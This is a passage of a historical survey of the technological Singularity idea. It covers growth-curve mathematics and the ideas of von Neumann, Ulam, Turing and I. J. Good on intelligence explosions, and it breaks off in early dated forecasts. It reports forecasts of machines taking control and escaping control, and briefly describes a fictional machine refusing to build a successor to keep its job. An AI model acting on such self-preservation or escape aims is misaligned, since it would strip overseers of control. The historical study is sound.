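# The forecast of a technological Singularity, from the first computers to 2026

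## What is meant by a technological Singularity

The technological Singularity is a forecast threshold, usually the arrival of machines more intelligent than people, beyond which human affairs would change too fast or too much for anyone to predict. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed it since the middle of the twentieth century, and economists now build formal models of it. The term has never had a single agreed meaning. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings in the literature and complained that writers often conflate several of them. He noted that some critics wanted to drop the word. It is still in use, so readers have to check which meaning the author of each forecast intended.

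### Two borrowed senses of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined or becomes infinite. The function 1/(10 − t), for example, has a singularity at t = 10. At t = 0 it equals 0.1, at t = 9 it equals 1, and at t = 9.9 it equals 10. It keeps growing as t approaches 10, where it has no value because one cannot divide by zero.

Physicists use the word "singularity" for a breakdown in the structure of space and time. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, allows for black holes, which are regions that nothing can leave, not even light. A typical black hole has a singularity at its centre, which Lumen Learning's astronomy text *Black Holes* describes as a place of infinite density and zero volume. An observer outside the black hole can see nothing that happens past its boundary, the event horizon. Physicists disagree about what the singularity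 is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), many think that general relativity's description fails at that point.

Writers on technology have drawn on both mathematics and physics. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten traces the term to mathematics and explains it as a growth rate that goes to infinity. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who gave the word its present use, also compared the coming change to a black hole. Someone using the mathematical sense expects a curve that rises without limit at some date. The event horizon of a black hole suggests a limit on what people can know beforehand, which could exist even if every measurable quantity stayed finite.

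### Three claims under one name

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted discussion of the Singularity into three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, a 2007 essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog. For each, he separated a modest core claim from a strong one.

The core claim of the first school, accelerating change, is that technological advances speed up further advances, so people underestimate future change by expecting about as much as they have already lived through. The strong form of the claim is that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves that forecasters can use to predict the dates of future inventions, including artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky's chief example of an advocate is Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and author. Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity, part of which appears in the Foundation for American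 Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, refers to the pace of change and the depth of its effect on human life, and does not require anything to become infinite.

In an intelligence explosion, intelligence produces technology that produces greater intelligence, which can then produce better technology, and so on. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, put the argument in terms of machines that design better machines. Yudkowsky counts himself in this school, and his strong version compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process has produced minds far beyond the human level. Researchers still state the core claim in much the same way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes AI systems that enlarge the AI research workforce, which then builds better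 systems that enlarge it again. The paper describes the evidence for this as preliminary and sometimes mixed.

The remaining school, which Yudkowsky calls the Event Horizon, concerns prediction. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind from the past, and stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about that future. Supporters argue that one must play as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move, so one must be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to know what it will do. But a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict with some confidence that it will win, and a forecast about outcomes may be all that anyone needs.

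Yudkowsky names Vinge as the advocate of this school, but Vinge's own statement was milder. In *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list, Vinge (1998) summarized his point by saying that superhuman intelligence looks like a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress after it would be "qualitatively less understandable" than progress before. This is a much weaker claim than saying that later progress would be unpredictable. In the same message, Vinge ranked several scenarios by likelihood, though he admitted that he had no business doing so.

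The core claims of the three schools support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, past the arrival of machines more intelligent than people to the year 2099. If the strong prediction claim is correct, nobody can make such a forecast, since it requires guessing what a superior mind will do. If the strong explosion claim is correct, the forecast is wrong because progress would speed up beyond the old curve once machines did the engineering.

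Each claim can therefore be true while another is false. Computers could keep getting cheaper at a steady percentage rate for decades without any machine improving its own design, which would be accelerating change without an explosion. An explosion could also follow a long period of slow progress. And machines could far surpass people while keeping to goals that their makers understood, which would make much of the result predictable.

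The three claims also differ in what counts as evidence. Historical series on population, output or computing power are relevant to the claim of accelerating change. Sandberg thinks such data can probably neither support nor refute the other two claims, because those concern what happens after an event that has no precedent in the series. For example, a long record of falling computer prices does not show that a machine could redesign itself.

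### One equation and its curves

Much of the argument about the Singularity turns on the shape of a growth curve, and one equation covers most of the shapes:

dI/dt = k·I^p

Here I is the level of machine intelligence, or of technology generally, on any chosen scale. The left side is the speed at which I increases. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly the current level feeds back into further growth. Dividing both sides by I gives the percentage growth rate, k·I^(p−1). The cases differ in how this rate changes as I increases.

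If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as I rises. The level still grows, but each doubling takes longer than the last, which is one way to express diminishing returns.

If p equals 1, the percentage growth rate is always k. This is exponential growth, with the solution I = I0·e^(kt), where I0 is the starting level. The doubling time is ln 2/k, so with k = 0.1 a year it is always about 6.9 years. Felten gives the example of a bank account, which at 1% a year doubles in about 70 years whatever the balance. No date on an exponential curve is special. The curve looks steep at the right-hand edge of any chart because of the chart's scale.

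If p is above 1, the percentage rate rises with I, and the growth is hyperbolic. Solving the equation gives

I^(1−p) = I0^(1−p) − k(p−1)t

The exponent on the left is negative, so I becomes infinite when the right side falls to zero. That happens at the date

t* = I0^(1−p) / (k(p−1))

With the same starting level and k, and p = 2, the solution is I = 1/(1 − 0.1t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1/(0.1 × 1), or 10 years. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 10 years.

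The date of the singularity depends heavily on the exponent p. The singularity is 20 years away if p = 1.5 and 100 years away if p = 1.1, and it never happens if p = 1. A small error in estimating p can therefore change whether a model contains a singularity.

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones study the same equation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They write the exponent as 1 + φ and set k to 1, so the stock of ideas becomes infinite at time 1/(φ·A0^φ), where A0 is the starting stock. In one of their examples, AI has replaced people in all research tasks, and this kind of growth follows.

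Growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic. Sandberg gives two similar equations. In the first, X grows at the rate (1 + log X)·X, and the solution, starting from 1, is exp(e^t − 1). It passes 190 million by t = 3 but is finite at every date. The second equation squares the logarithm, and its solution, exp(tan t), becomes infinite before t reaches 1.6.

Researchers disagree about how easily a real feedback process could produce an infinite value. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reaches infinity in finite time under exactly the conditions that make its growth rate keep rising. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that models inspired by economics make infinity look easier to reach than it is. Its argument depends on the generation time, which is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. If each generation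 of AI needs a fixed time to produce the next, growth never reaches infinity in finite time, however large the improvements are. Reaching it requires the generation time to fall rapidly towards zero. The chain reaction in Yudkowsky's comparison, if its generation time were fixed, would grow exponentially but would not reach infinity at any finite date.

### What an infinite value means

An infinite value marks the point where a model is no longer valid, and is not a prediction about the world. In the worked example, the model gives infinite intelligence after ten years, so its assumptions, k constant and p = 2, cannot both hold up to that date. Researchers who use such models generally read them this way. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), which starts from an existing model of AI-driven software progress, reports that the model's developers took its infinite value as the point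 where the model breaks down.

Some growth theorists have gone further and rejected every model with p above 1, because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg objects that a model of a complicated process doesn't have to hold for all time. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists use it where it works. Sandberg thinks a growth model should be judged by how well it fits the past and present, and that a predicted infinity suggests some factor missing from the equation will become dominant before that point.

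The missing factor may be a ceiling. Logistic growth looks exponential at first, slows as it nears a limit, and levels off, tracing an S-shaped curve. Its equation adds one term to the exponential case:

dI/dt = k·I·(1 − I/K)

K is the ceiling on I. While I is small compared with K, the bracketed term is close to 1 and has almost no effect. As I approaches K, the term shrinks to zero and growth stops. The table shows three curves that start at I = 1 with k = 0.1 a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100.

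| Years | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) | Logistic (K = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 | 2.42 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 | 2.65 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite | 2.67 |
| 50 | 148 | no value | 60 |

After ten years the exponential and logistic curves differ by about 2%, which is too little to detect in most real measurements. The logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, which it reaches here after about 46 years, and then its growth slows. A few writers have used "Singularity" for this midpoint. Yudkowsky dismissed that usage as a definition without an argument, since nothing in particular follows from reaching the point of fastest growth.

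*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats levelling off as the normal outcome in finite natural systems, where frictions slow growth long before anything becomes infinite. But the existence of a ceiling means little unless its height is also known. Growth that levelled off at a million times the present level would still bring enough change to count as a Singularity for most people who forecast one.

Felten saw no theoretical basis for a literal singularity and wrote that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied in the comments that human population had done so over the long run, with its growth rate rising from 0.001% a year through 0.01% and 0.1% to 1%. Christiano accepted that the rise could not continue indefinitely. He asked instead whether the economy could reach growth of 10% or 100% a year before it met its limits, which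 is a more useful question because it does not depend on growth becoming infinite. He thought that most people would call a large enough increase a Singularity.

Common usage has changed in the same way. *From AGI to ASI* notes in a footnote that people now say "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid take-off in AI, whether or not the mathematics contains a singularity. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of explosion, which helps in reading older texts. In a Type I explosion, growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every moment; in a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They read Vinge as forecasting Type II, which is doubtful, since neither of his two sentences from 1998 mentions a growth rate. They place Kurzweil under Type I, and his definition fits that better.

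The idea of a technological Singularity comes from the computing of the 1940s to the 1960s, when John von Neumann spoke of an approaching singularity in human history and I. J. Good published his 1965 paper. Ray Kurzweil, the idea's best-known advocate, predicts the Singularity will happen in 2045.

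## The first computers and the idea of a threshold, 1945–1965

The first people to write about machines surpassing their makers had only very weak computers. Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania finished the ENIAC in 1945. It contained nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes, the glass valves that computers used before transistors. It did about 5,000 additions a second, and its working memory held twenty ten-digit numbers. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958) that, broadly speaking, each new problem required its own wiring.

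In his obituary of the Hungarian-born mathematician John von Neumann, Ulam credits him with a way round this. In 1944 and 1945 von Neumann worked out how a machine with fixed circuits could solve many different problems by following coded instructions. He supervised the construction of a computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that stored 1,024 words of 40 binary digits each, which is about 5 kilobytes, or two pages of typing. Ulam writes that one calculation, on the course of a thermonuclear reaction, took more than a billion elementary operations. At the ENIAC's rate for additions, a billion steps would take more than two days, even without a fault.

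Computer faults were common, and in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, I. J. Good (1962) recalled a cliché from the conferences of those years, that a computer will do only what its programmers tell it to do, except when it goes wrong. Most scientists at the time thought intelligent machines were impossible. By 1962, programs could play draughts and prove elementary theorems. Good's favourite example was a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, in which the program compared the triangle AOB with its mirror image, BOA, and found them congruent. The proof dates from antiquity, but Good thought it was better than the ones the programmers would have found. He admitted that the programs had not yet produced much original thought.

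Fiction writers had imagined machines overtaking humans before the first computers were built. In *Erewhon* (1872), Samuel Butler described a country whose people had destroyed their machines after a scholar argued that machines were evolving faster than humans and would come to rule them. In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines design better machines and outlast humanity. Neither writer had a theory of how a machine could build something more capable than itself.

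### Von Neumann's threshold of complexity

Von Neumann wanted a general theory of automata, a word he applied to both computers and living things. He presented part of it in September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium, a meeting on the brain and behaviour in Pasadena, California, and published the lecture in 1951 as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. One of his questions was whether a machine can build another as complicated as itself. Living things copy themselves without losing complexity, and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones. Ordinary experience suggests that machines cannot do this. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts, because it has to contain some plan of the part as well as the means of carrying out the plan. If the same is true of every machine, each generation of machines built by other machines must be simpler than the last.

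Von Neumann showed that machines could in principle do the same. He imagined an automaton with a supply of elementary parts around it, and gave it three components:

- A, a constructor, which reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from the parts.
- B, a copier, which duplicates any description.
- C, a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier in turn and attaches the duplicate description to the newly built machine.

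The three together form a machine, D, which is given a description of itself. The constructor builds a second D, the copier duplicates the description, and the controller attaches the duplicate to the new machine. The new machine then has everything the original had and can repeat the process.

The description covers only D, and the copier duplicates the description without having to interpret it. This avoids an infinite regress, in which the description would have to include a description of itself, and so on. Von Neumann compared the description to a gene, five years before Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA.

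The design also allows for growth. If the description covers D and an additional machine F, the automaton will build F as well as a copy of itself, and so will its descendants. An accidental change to the description of F passes to later generations, while a change to the description of D usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann compared these changes to mutations.

Von Neumann concluded that an automaton must reach some minimum level of complexity before it can build others as complicated as itself, or more so. Below that threshold, it can build only simpler ones. He gave no figure for the threshold. He admitted that his notion of complexity was vague, and he used a count of elementary parts as a rough measure. He fell ill in 1955 and died in February 1957. Ulam wrote that von Neumann had been able to make only a beginning on the theory.

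Von Neumann's theory is the first worked-out account of machines that could build more complicated machines, but it falls well short of describing an intelligence explosion. An automaton could become more complicated without becoming more intelligent, for example by adding parts that do nothing useful. The theory also gives no rate at which complexity increases. A machine that produced one slightly more complicated successor every century would be above his threshold, and so are living things, which took billions of years to evolve the human brain. Von Neumann proved that no law of logic forces machines to decline in complexity from one generation to the next. A forecast of rapid improvement needs further premises about how large the improvements are and how quickly they come.

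### The brain and the crowded planet

In his last years von Neumann compared computers with the brain in *The Computer and the Brain*, a set of lectures he wrote for Yale University. He was too ill to give them, and Yale published the unfinished text in 1958. He estimated that artificial components were 10,000 to 100,000 times as fast as neurons, but that neurons had the advantage in size and energy use by a factor of 100 million to a billion. Combining these estimates, he found that a given volume of brain could perform about 10,000 times as many elementary operations a second as the same volume of computer.

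The comparison led von Neumann to expect brains and computers to be designed differently. A brain has a vast number of slow parts and does many things at once, while a computer of the 1950s had a few thousand fast parts and did things mostly one after another. He also thought that nerve signals carried two or three decimal digits of accuracy, against ten or twelve in a computer, so the brain could not be using long chains of exact arithmetic. Assuming that the brain keeps every signal it receives, he estimated a person's memory over sixty years at 2.8 × 10^20 binary digits. That assumption is extreme. The resulting figure is nearly seven quadrillion times the main memory of the Princeton machine, and he did not estimate when computers would close the gap.

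Von Neumann had already written about the future of technology for a wider public in *Can We Survive Technology?*, an essay in *Fortune* magazine in June 1955. He argued that technology had become too powerful for the size of the planet. In earlier periods, countries had dealt with the strains of industrial growth by expanding into new territory. By 1955 a single technology could affect the whole world, and there was nowhere left to expand. His examples were nuclear energy, faster communications, automation and control of the climate. He seriously hoped to control the climate, and according to Ulam, he believed that science was close to predicting the weather and might later be able to change the climate.

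Von Neumann thought it was impossible to ban the dangerous technologies and keep the useful ones, because the knowledge needed to improve a climate is the same knowledge needed to damage an enemy's. He offered no general solution. He thought people would have to rely on patience, flexibility and intelligence, and make a long series of small correct decisions. The essay treats computers as a means of automating industry and does not forecast machines more intelligent than people.

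### Ulam's report of a "singularity"

The word "singularity" comes from Ulam's obituary of von Neumann. Among his personal recollections, Ulam describes a conversation with him about how technology was advancing faster and faster and people's way of life was changing with it. Together, these trends seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam reports nothing more of the conversation and does not say when it took place.

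Ulam's obituary of von Neumann does not support the claims, often made in popular accounts, that von Neumann coined the term "technological singularity" or predicted superhuman AI. Ulam's sentence about the singularity does not contain the phrase "technological singularity", and it is unclear from the sentence who used the word "singularity". In the sentence just before, Ulam puts von Neumann's words in quotation marks, on the possibility that people would lose interest in science, but he uses no quotation marks for the singularity. The word may have been von Neumann's, or Ulam may have chosen it when he summarized their conversation afterwards.

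Ulam liked mathematical metaphors. On the next page he describes how von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his views of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method of extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. "Essential singularity" is a technical term from the same branch of mathematics. A function takes almost every possible value near an essential singularity, however closely one approaches the point. For example, the function e^(1/z) has one at z = 0, where it grows without limit if z approaches from the positive side and shrinks to zero if z approaches from the negative side. If either man meant the term technically, it suggests erratic behaviour near a point more than a quantity that rises to infinity, but "essential" may have been meant only in its ordinary sense.

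The draft of the obituary, included in the letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), does not identify the speaker either. Ulam sent it on 30 December 1957 to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, calling it hasty and asking what to leave out or add. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. Ulam did alter some nearby phrases before publication, including "analytic prolongation", which became "analytic continuation". The singularity sentence is the same in both versions, so it was not a late editorial addition.

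The subject of the sentence, technology and human life in general, is clearer than its authorship. That subject fits the *Fortune* essay, and Ulam discusses the theory of automata separately, thirty pages later. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge credited von Neumann with the word but added that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, not superhuman intellect. Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". The sentence therefore belongs with the claims about accelerating change and the limits of prediction, and does not support the claim that machines will improve themselves.

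Ulam also judged von Neumann as a forecaster. He found most of von Neumann's guesses about the politics that led to the Second World War, and about the war itself, amazingly correct. After 1945 von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but he was wrong. Ulam suspected that von Neumann took too rational a view of historical events, perhaps under the influence of game theory, the mathematics of strategy that he had helped create.

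### Turing on the radio

Alan Turing had thought about machines overtaking people some years before Ulam's obituary appeared. He gave his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, in which a panel debated each guest's talk. The regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi.

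Turing's heretical claim was that a machine could be made to imitate the human mind very closely. He proposed to build a machine that learned from experience and to have it taught by a schoolmaster who did not know how it worked inside. The teacher would use one key to signal pleasure and another to signal pain, and the machine would come to favour behaviour that led to the pleasure signal. Turing also wanted the machine to keep a record of its experiences and, at a later stage, of its own earlier thoughts. He expected it to make mistakes, as people do, and did not consider this a defect.

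Towards the end of his talk, Turing assumed for the sake of argument that machines of this kind were possible, and asked what would follow. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes his answer. He said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. His reasons were that the machines would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He referred his listeners to Butler's *Erewhon* for how the machines might take control.

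Turing's reasons differ from the later argument for an intelligence explosion. His machines get ahead by learning for longer than people can and by learning from each other, not by designing better machines. This would be enough for them to overtake people, but it doesn't imply that their progress would keep speeding up afterwards. He also didn't estimate how fast a machine would learn, so "not long" wasn't based on a calculation.

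In another BBC broadcast of 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing considered whether people could stay in charge of machines. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes the passage in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. Turing said that even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps "by turning off the power at strategic moments", they would "as a species, feel greatly humbled". He called this a danger that could reasonably cause anxiety, and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

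### Good's first versions, 1959 and 1962

Irving John Good, usually known as Jack, had been Turing's statistician at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. He added the step that Turing left out, the idea of an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser's timeline dates this idea to 1959, but Good's own references go back to a book review he published in 1951.

Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) grew out of a lecture at an IBM research laboratory in December 1958. It is mainly about the perceptron, a simple artificial neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had recently invented. On the last page, Good supposes that someone has designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. Its owners can then have it design an even better one. "At this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur", he wrote. He predicted that people would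 hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result could be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought it was important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also described a threshold in this lecture. He thought that an artificial brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which would produce useful results earlier, lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

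In the 1962 essay, Good compared the machines leading up to the threshold to a small lizard, a human baby and Newton. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of the lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only the last million of them in human form, so most of the work lay in the early stages. One could probably get from the lizard to the baby at many times the expense. A further small percentage of the cost would be enough to match Newton and then surpass him. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and much more economical one.

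Good predicted that an "explosive development in science" would follow, meaning progress far faster than in any science before. Medicine would make great advances every month. He expected overpopulation, because the machines would eliminate disease, and unemployment, because their robots would be efficient. The machines would have to compensate for these problems by giving political and economic advice. He wanted there eventually to be only one machine, controlled by the United Nations, to prevent conflict between machines. If America and Russia each built one first, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge.

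Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he allowed that it might have one. In that case, computers would be useful for searching information and translating languages but would not have much inspiration. In a note, he suggested that a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organize, as large businesses and countries sometimes do. An editor of the volume added that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

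### The argument of 1965

Good's best-known statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He based it on talks given in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a draft in April 1963 and revised it slightly a year later. The argument takes up one paragraph of a long paper, most of which is about the brain, language and probability. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

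1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
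5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Step 1 is a definition, so it cannot show that such a machine is possible. Good defended that possibility elsewhere in the paper, with his estimates of cost and his theory of the brain. Step 2 is hard to dispute. The argument depends mainly on steps 3 and 4, and each relies on an assumption that Good did not state.

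Steps 1 and 2 imply that the machine designs better than any person. Step 3 makes the stronger claim that it can design something better than itself. Steps 1 and 2 support this claim more strongly if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, because a better designer should be able to improve on their work. The support is weaker if people arrived at the machine by trial and error, or by training a network they did not fully understand, because the machine might understand no better than they did how to increase its intelligence. Good expected the first machine to come from such a network. The support is also weak if the first machine is already close to the best that anyone could build.

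Step 4 needs the improvements to continue without shrinking too quickly. Suppose that the first machine designs one 10% better than itself, the second designs one 5% better, and each later gain is half the size of the last. Every machine is better than its predecessor, as step 3 requires, but no machine, however long the series, would be more than about 21% better than the first. Good also assumed that each generation would take little time and money to produce. Later researchers have examined these assumptions in detail, but in the 1965 paper Good wrote only that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

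In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, a British computing expert, argued on television that nobody needed a machine only as intelligent as a person, because people could already produce human brains more easily in the ordinary way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could also build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost.

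Good made the same assumption when he wrote about the baby Newton in 1962 and the critical size in 1959. In all three texts, he places the ordinary human level close to the point where machines far surpass people, so that builders who reach the first need only modest further effort to reach the second. He gives little evidence for this. The best is his observation that evolution produced the human form in the last small part of its history, but that shows how long the step took under natural selection, not how much work the next one would take engineers.

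Good did not use the word "Singularity" in the paper. He came closest to Vinge's later meaning in the conclusions, where he wrote that the intelligence explosion "will transform society in an unimaginable way".

### Docility, and what the machine would be worth

The benefit of the whole project depends on the proviso in step 5. Good asks for a machine docile enough to tell people how to control it, so its makers would have to rely on its cooperation before they had any other way to control it. A machine with the aim of escaping control would have no reason to give good advice. In 1959 Good had made the designers responsible for giving machines the aim of serving people. In 1965 he did not explain how anyone would make a machine docile or test whether it was. He remarked that writers outside science fiction seldom made the point. When he restated the argument in his conclusions, he left the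 proviso out.

Good spent more words on the opposite problem, a machine that refuses to design a better one. In one science-fiction story, a machine refuses because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied, as he had in 1962, that people could let the machine improve itself instead. By gradually acquiring new equipment, it could become unrecognizable without ever being replaced.

Good opened the paper by declaring that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". To estimate the value of such a machine, he used the economist C. F. Carter's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good called this amount a keynes. He thought that a million keynes, or £10^17, might not be too high a value for an ultraintelligent machine, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

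The cost was small by comparison. Good estimated that simulating every neuron of a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 for each artificial neuron. He doubted that funders would provide more than £100 million, a thousandth of a keynes, and even that might be difficult to raise before someone had built the machine. On his valuation, a £100 million gamble would break even with one chance in a billion of success.

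The calculation works only if success would be beneficial. Good wrote that the value was very large "although the sign is uncertain", and he named the possibility that the human race would become redundant. A small chance of success does not justify building a machine that might be worth plus or minus a million keynes. The investor first needs to know whether the good result is more likely than the bad one, which the calculation does not estimate. Despite the jokes about Keynes, Good was serious. He wrote that his remarks might appear fanciful to some readers but seemed to him "very real and urgent".

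### A machine modelled on the brain

Most of the 1965 paper concerns how to build the machine. Good thought that computers would soon send pulses about a million times as fast as neurons do. But the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, had about five billion neurons working at the same time, each with thousands of connections. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units or more operating at once. Wiring them together would be difficult, so he suggested giving the artificial neurons tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to nearly the same frequency, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning.

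Good adapted the organization of the network from a theory by the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb. In Hebb's theory, a word or an idea corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of neurons that become active together. Good thought that an assembly lasts up to about half a second and holds back the rest of the cortex during that time, so a person has roughly one conscious thought at a time. He added the idea of subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups within an assembly that stay active after it breaks up, typically for about ten seconds. These subassemblies, together with input from the senses, determine which assembly comes next.

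Good used the theory to explain how one thought leads to another. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies share subassemblies. A person reciting hundreds of digits of pi can continue because traces of the last several digits are still active, and six digits in a row may be enough to determine the next. Near the start, for example, 415926 leads to 5. Subassemblies could also hold the meaning of a sentence after its exact words are forgotten.

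He had an economic reason for spreading each memory over many neurons. A vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million possible pairs, so a machine with a separate unit for each word and a separate link for each pair would be very expensive, and most of it would be idle at any moment. It would be better to let every neuron take part in many memories. Good estimated how many by comparing the brain to a punched card, which can hold the greatest variety of patterns when half its positions have holes. If twenty ideas are active together and each uses a fraction f of the neurons, half the neurons are in use when

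(1 − f)^20 = 1/2

The solution is f = 0.034, so one word would occupy about a thirtieth of the cortex. He took the number twenty from the game of twenty questions and admitted the result was little better than a guess.

The machine would have to work with meanings for a similar reason of economy. If people can express each proposition in a hundred ways, a memory that stored sentences would need 10,000 links to connect two propositions, one for each pair of wordings, while a memory that stored meanings would need only one.

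The network would learn by reward and punishment, much as Turing had proposed. Each artificial synapse, or junction between neurons, would have a few possible strengths. It would have a small chance of moving up a step after a successful use and of moving down a step after a period of disuse. Good thought that such a network could pick up the meanings of words as a child does, so its builders would not first have to solve the problems of semantics. He offered this as speculation and hoped that experiments would improve or disprove the theory. The radio links were not adopted, but large artificial neural networks that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections are the basis of present-day AI.

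### Good's dates and his change of mind

Good gave three dates in six years. In the IBM lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, if anyone managed it within a century. Counted from the end of 1958, that gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed, "for what it is worth", that "all this will come to pass" in 1978. In the 1965 paper he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, also made dated forecasts in this period.

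The last date is more than twenty years later, but Good had not necessarily become less optimistic. A person whose best single guess is 1978 can also believe that the chance of success by 2000 is just over one half, particularly if he thinks the project may fail altogether. Good guessed all three dates after comparing the number and speed of components with those of the brain, and did not extrapolate from a trend. He also allowed for engineers being able to select designs intelligently, while evolution is blind and wasteful. He expected that by 1980 the achievements of people working closely with computers would persuade funders to make large grants, so his timetable also depended on money that nobody had promised.

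He returned to the subject in 1970, in a paper on the social repercussions of computers. He argued that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the consequences would be so great that people should already be considering them. He hoped experts would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and he called for an association to take up the matter.

Late in life Good seems to have given up the opening claim of his 1965 paper. James Barrat, an American writer and film-maker whose book on the dangers of AI was extracted in Gizmodo as *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent*, reported an autobiographical note that Good wrote in the third person in 1998, when he received an award for his work in computing. In it Good recalled his sentence about the survival of man, explained that he had written it during the Cold War, and said he now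 suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle that competition by joining together.

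## First dated forecasts and first objections, 1957–1973

Good based his dates on the number and speed of components, for a machine that nobody had begun to build. Alan Turing, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky named tasks and deadlines, so others could check their forecasts. Within a few years, critics raised objections about both the computers of the day and extending a trend into the future.

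### The forecasts and their grounds

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and has to decide which is the person. Turing believed that "in about fifty years' time" programmers could make a computer play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questions, would have no more than a 70% chance of being right, compared with 50% by guessing.

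Turing assumed a store of about 10^9 binary digits, or 125 megabytes, which he expected engineers to be able to build. He worried more about the programming, because he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to fill the store. He hoped to shorten the job by building a machine with the mind of a child and then teaching it. By 2000 an ordinary desktop computer had that much memory, but no program played the imitation game to his standard until the 2020s.

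Simon, a political scientist and economist, and Newell, a researcher at the RAND Corporation in California, gave themselves only ten years. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published a lecture that Simon had delivered to a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints its four forecasts. Within ten years:

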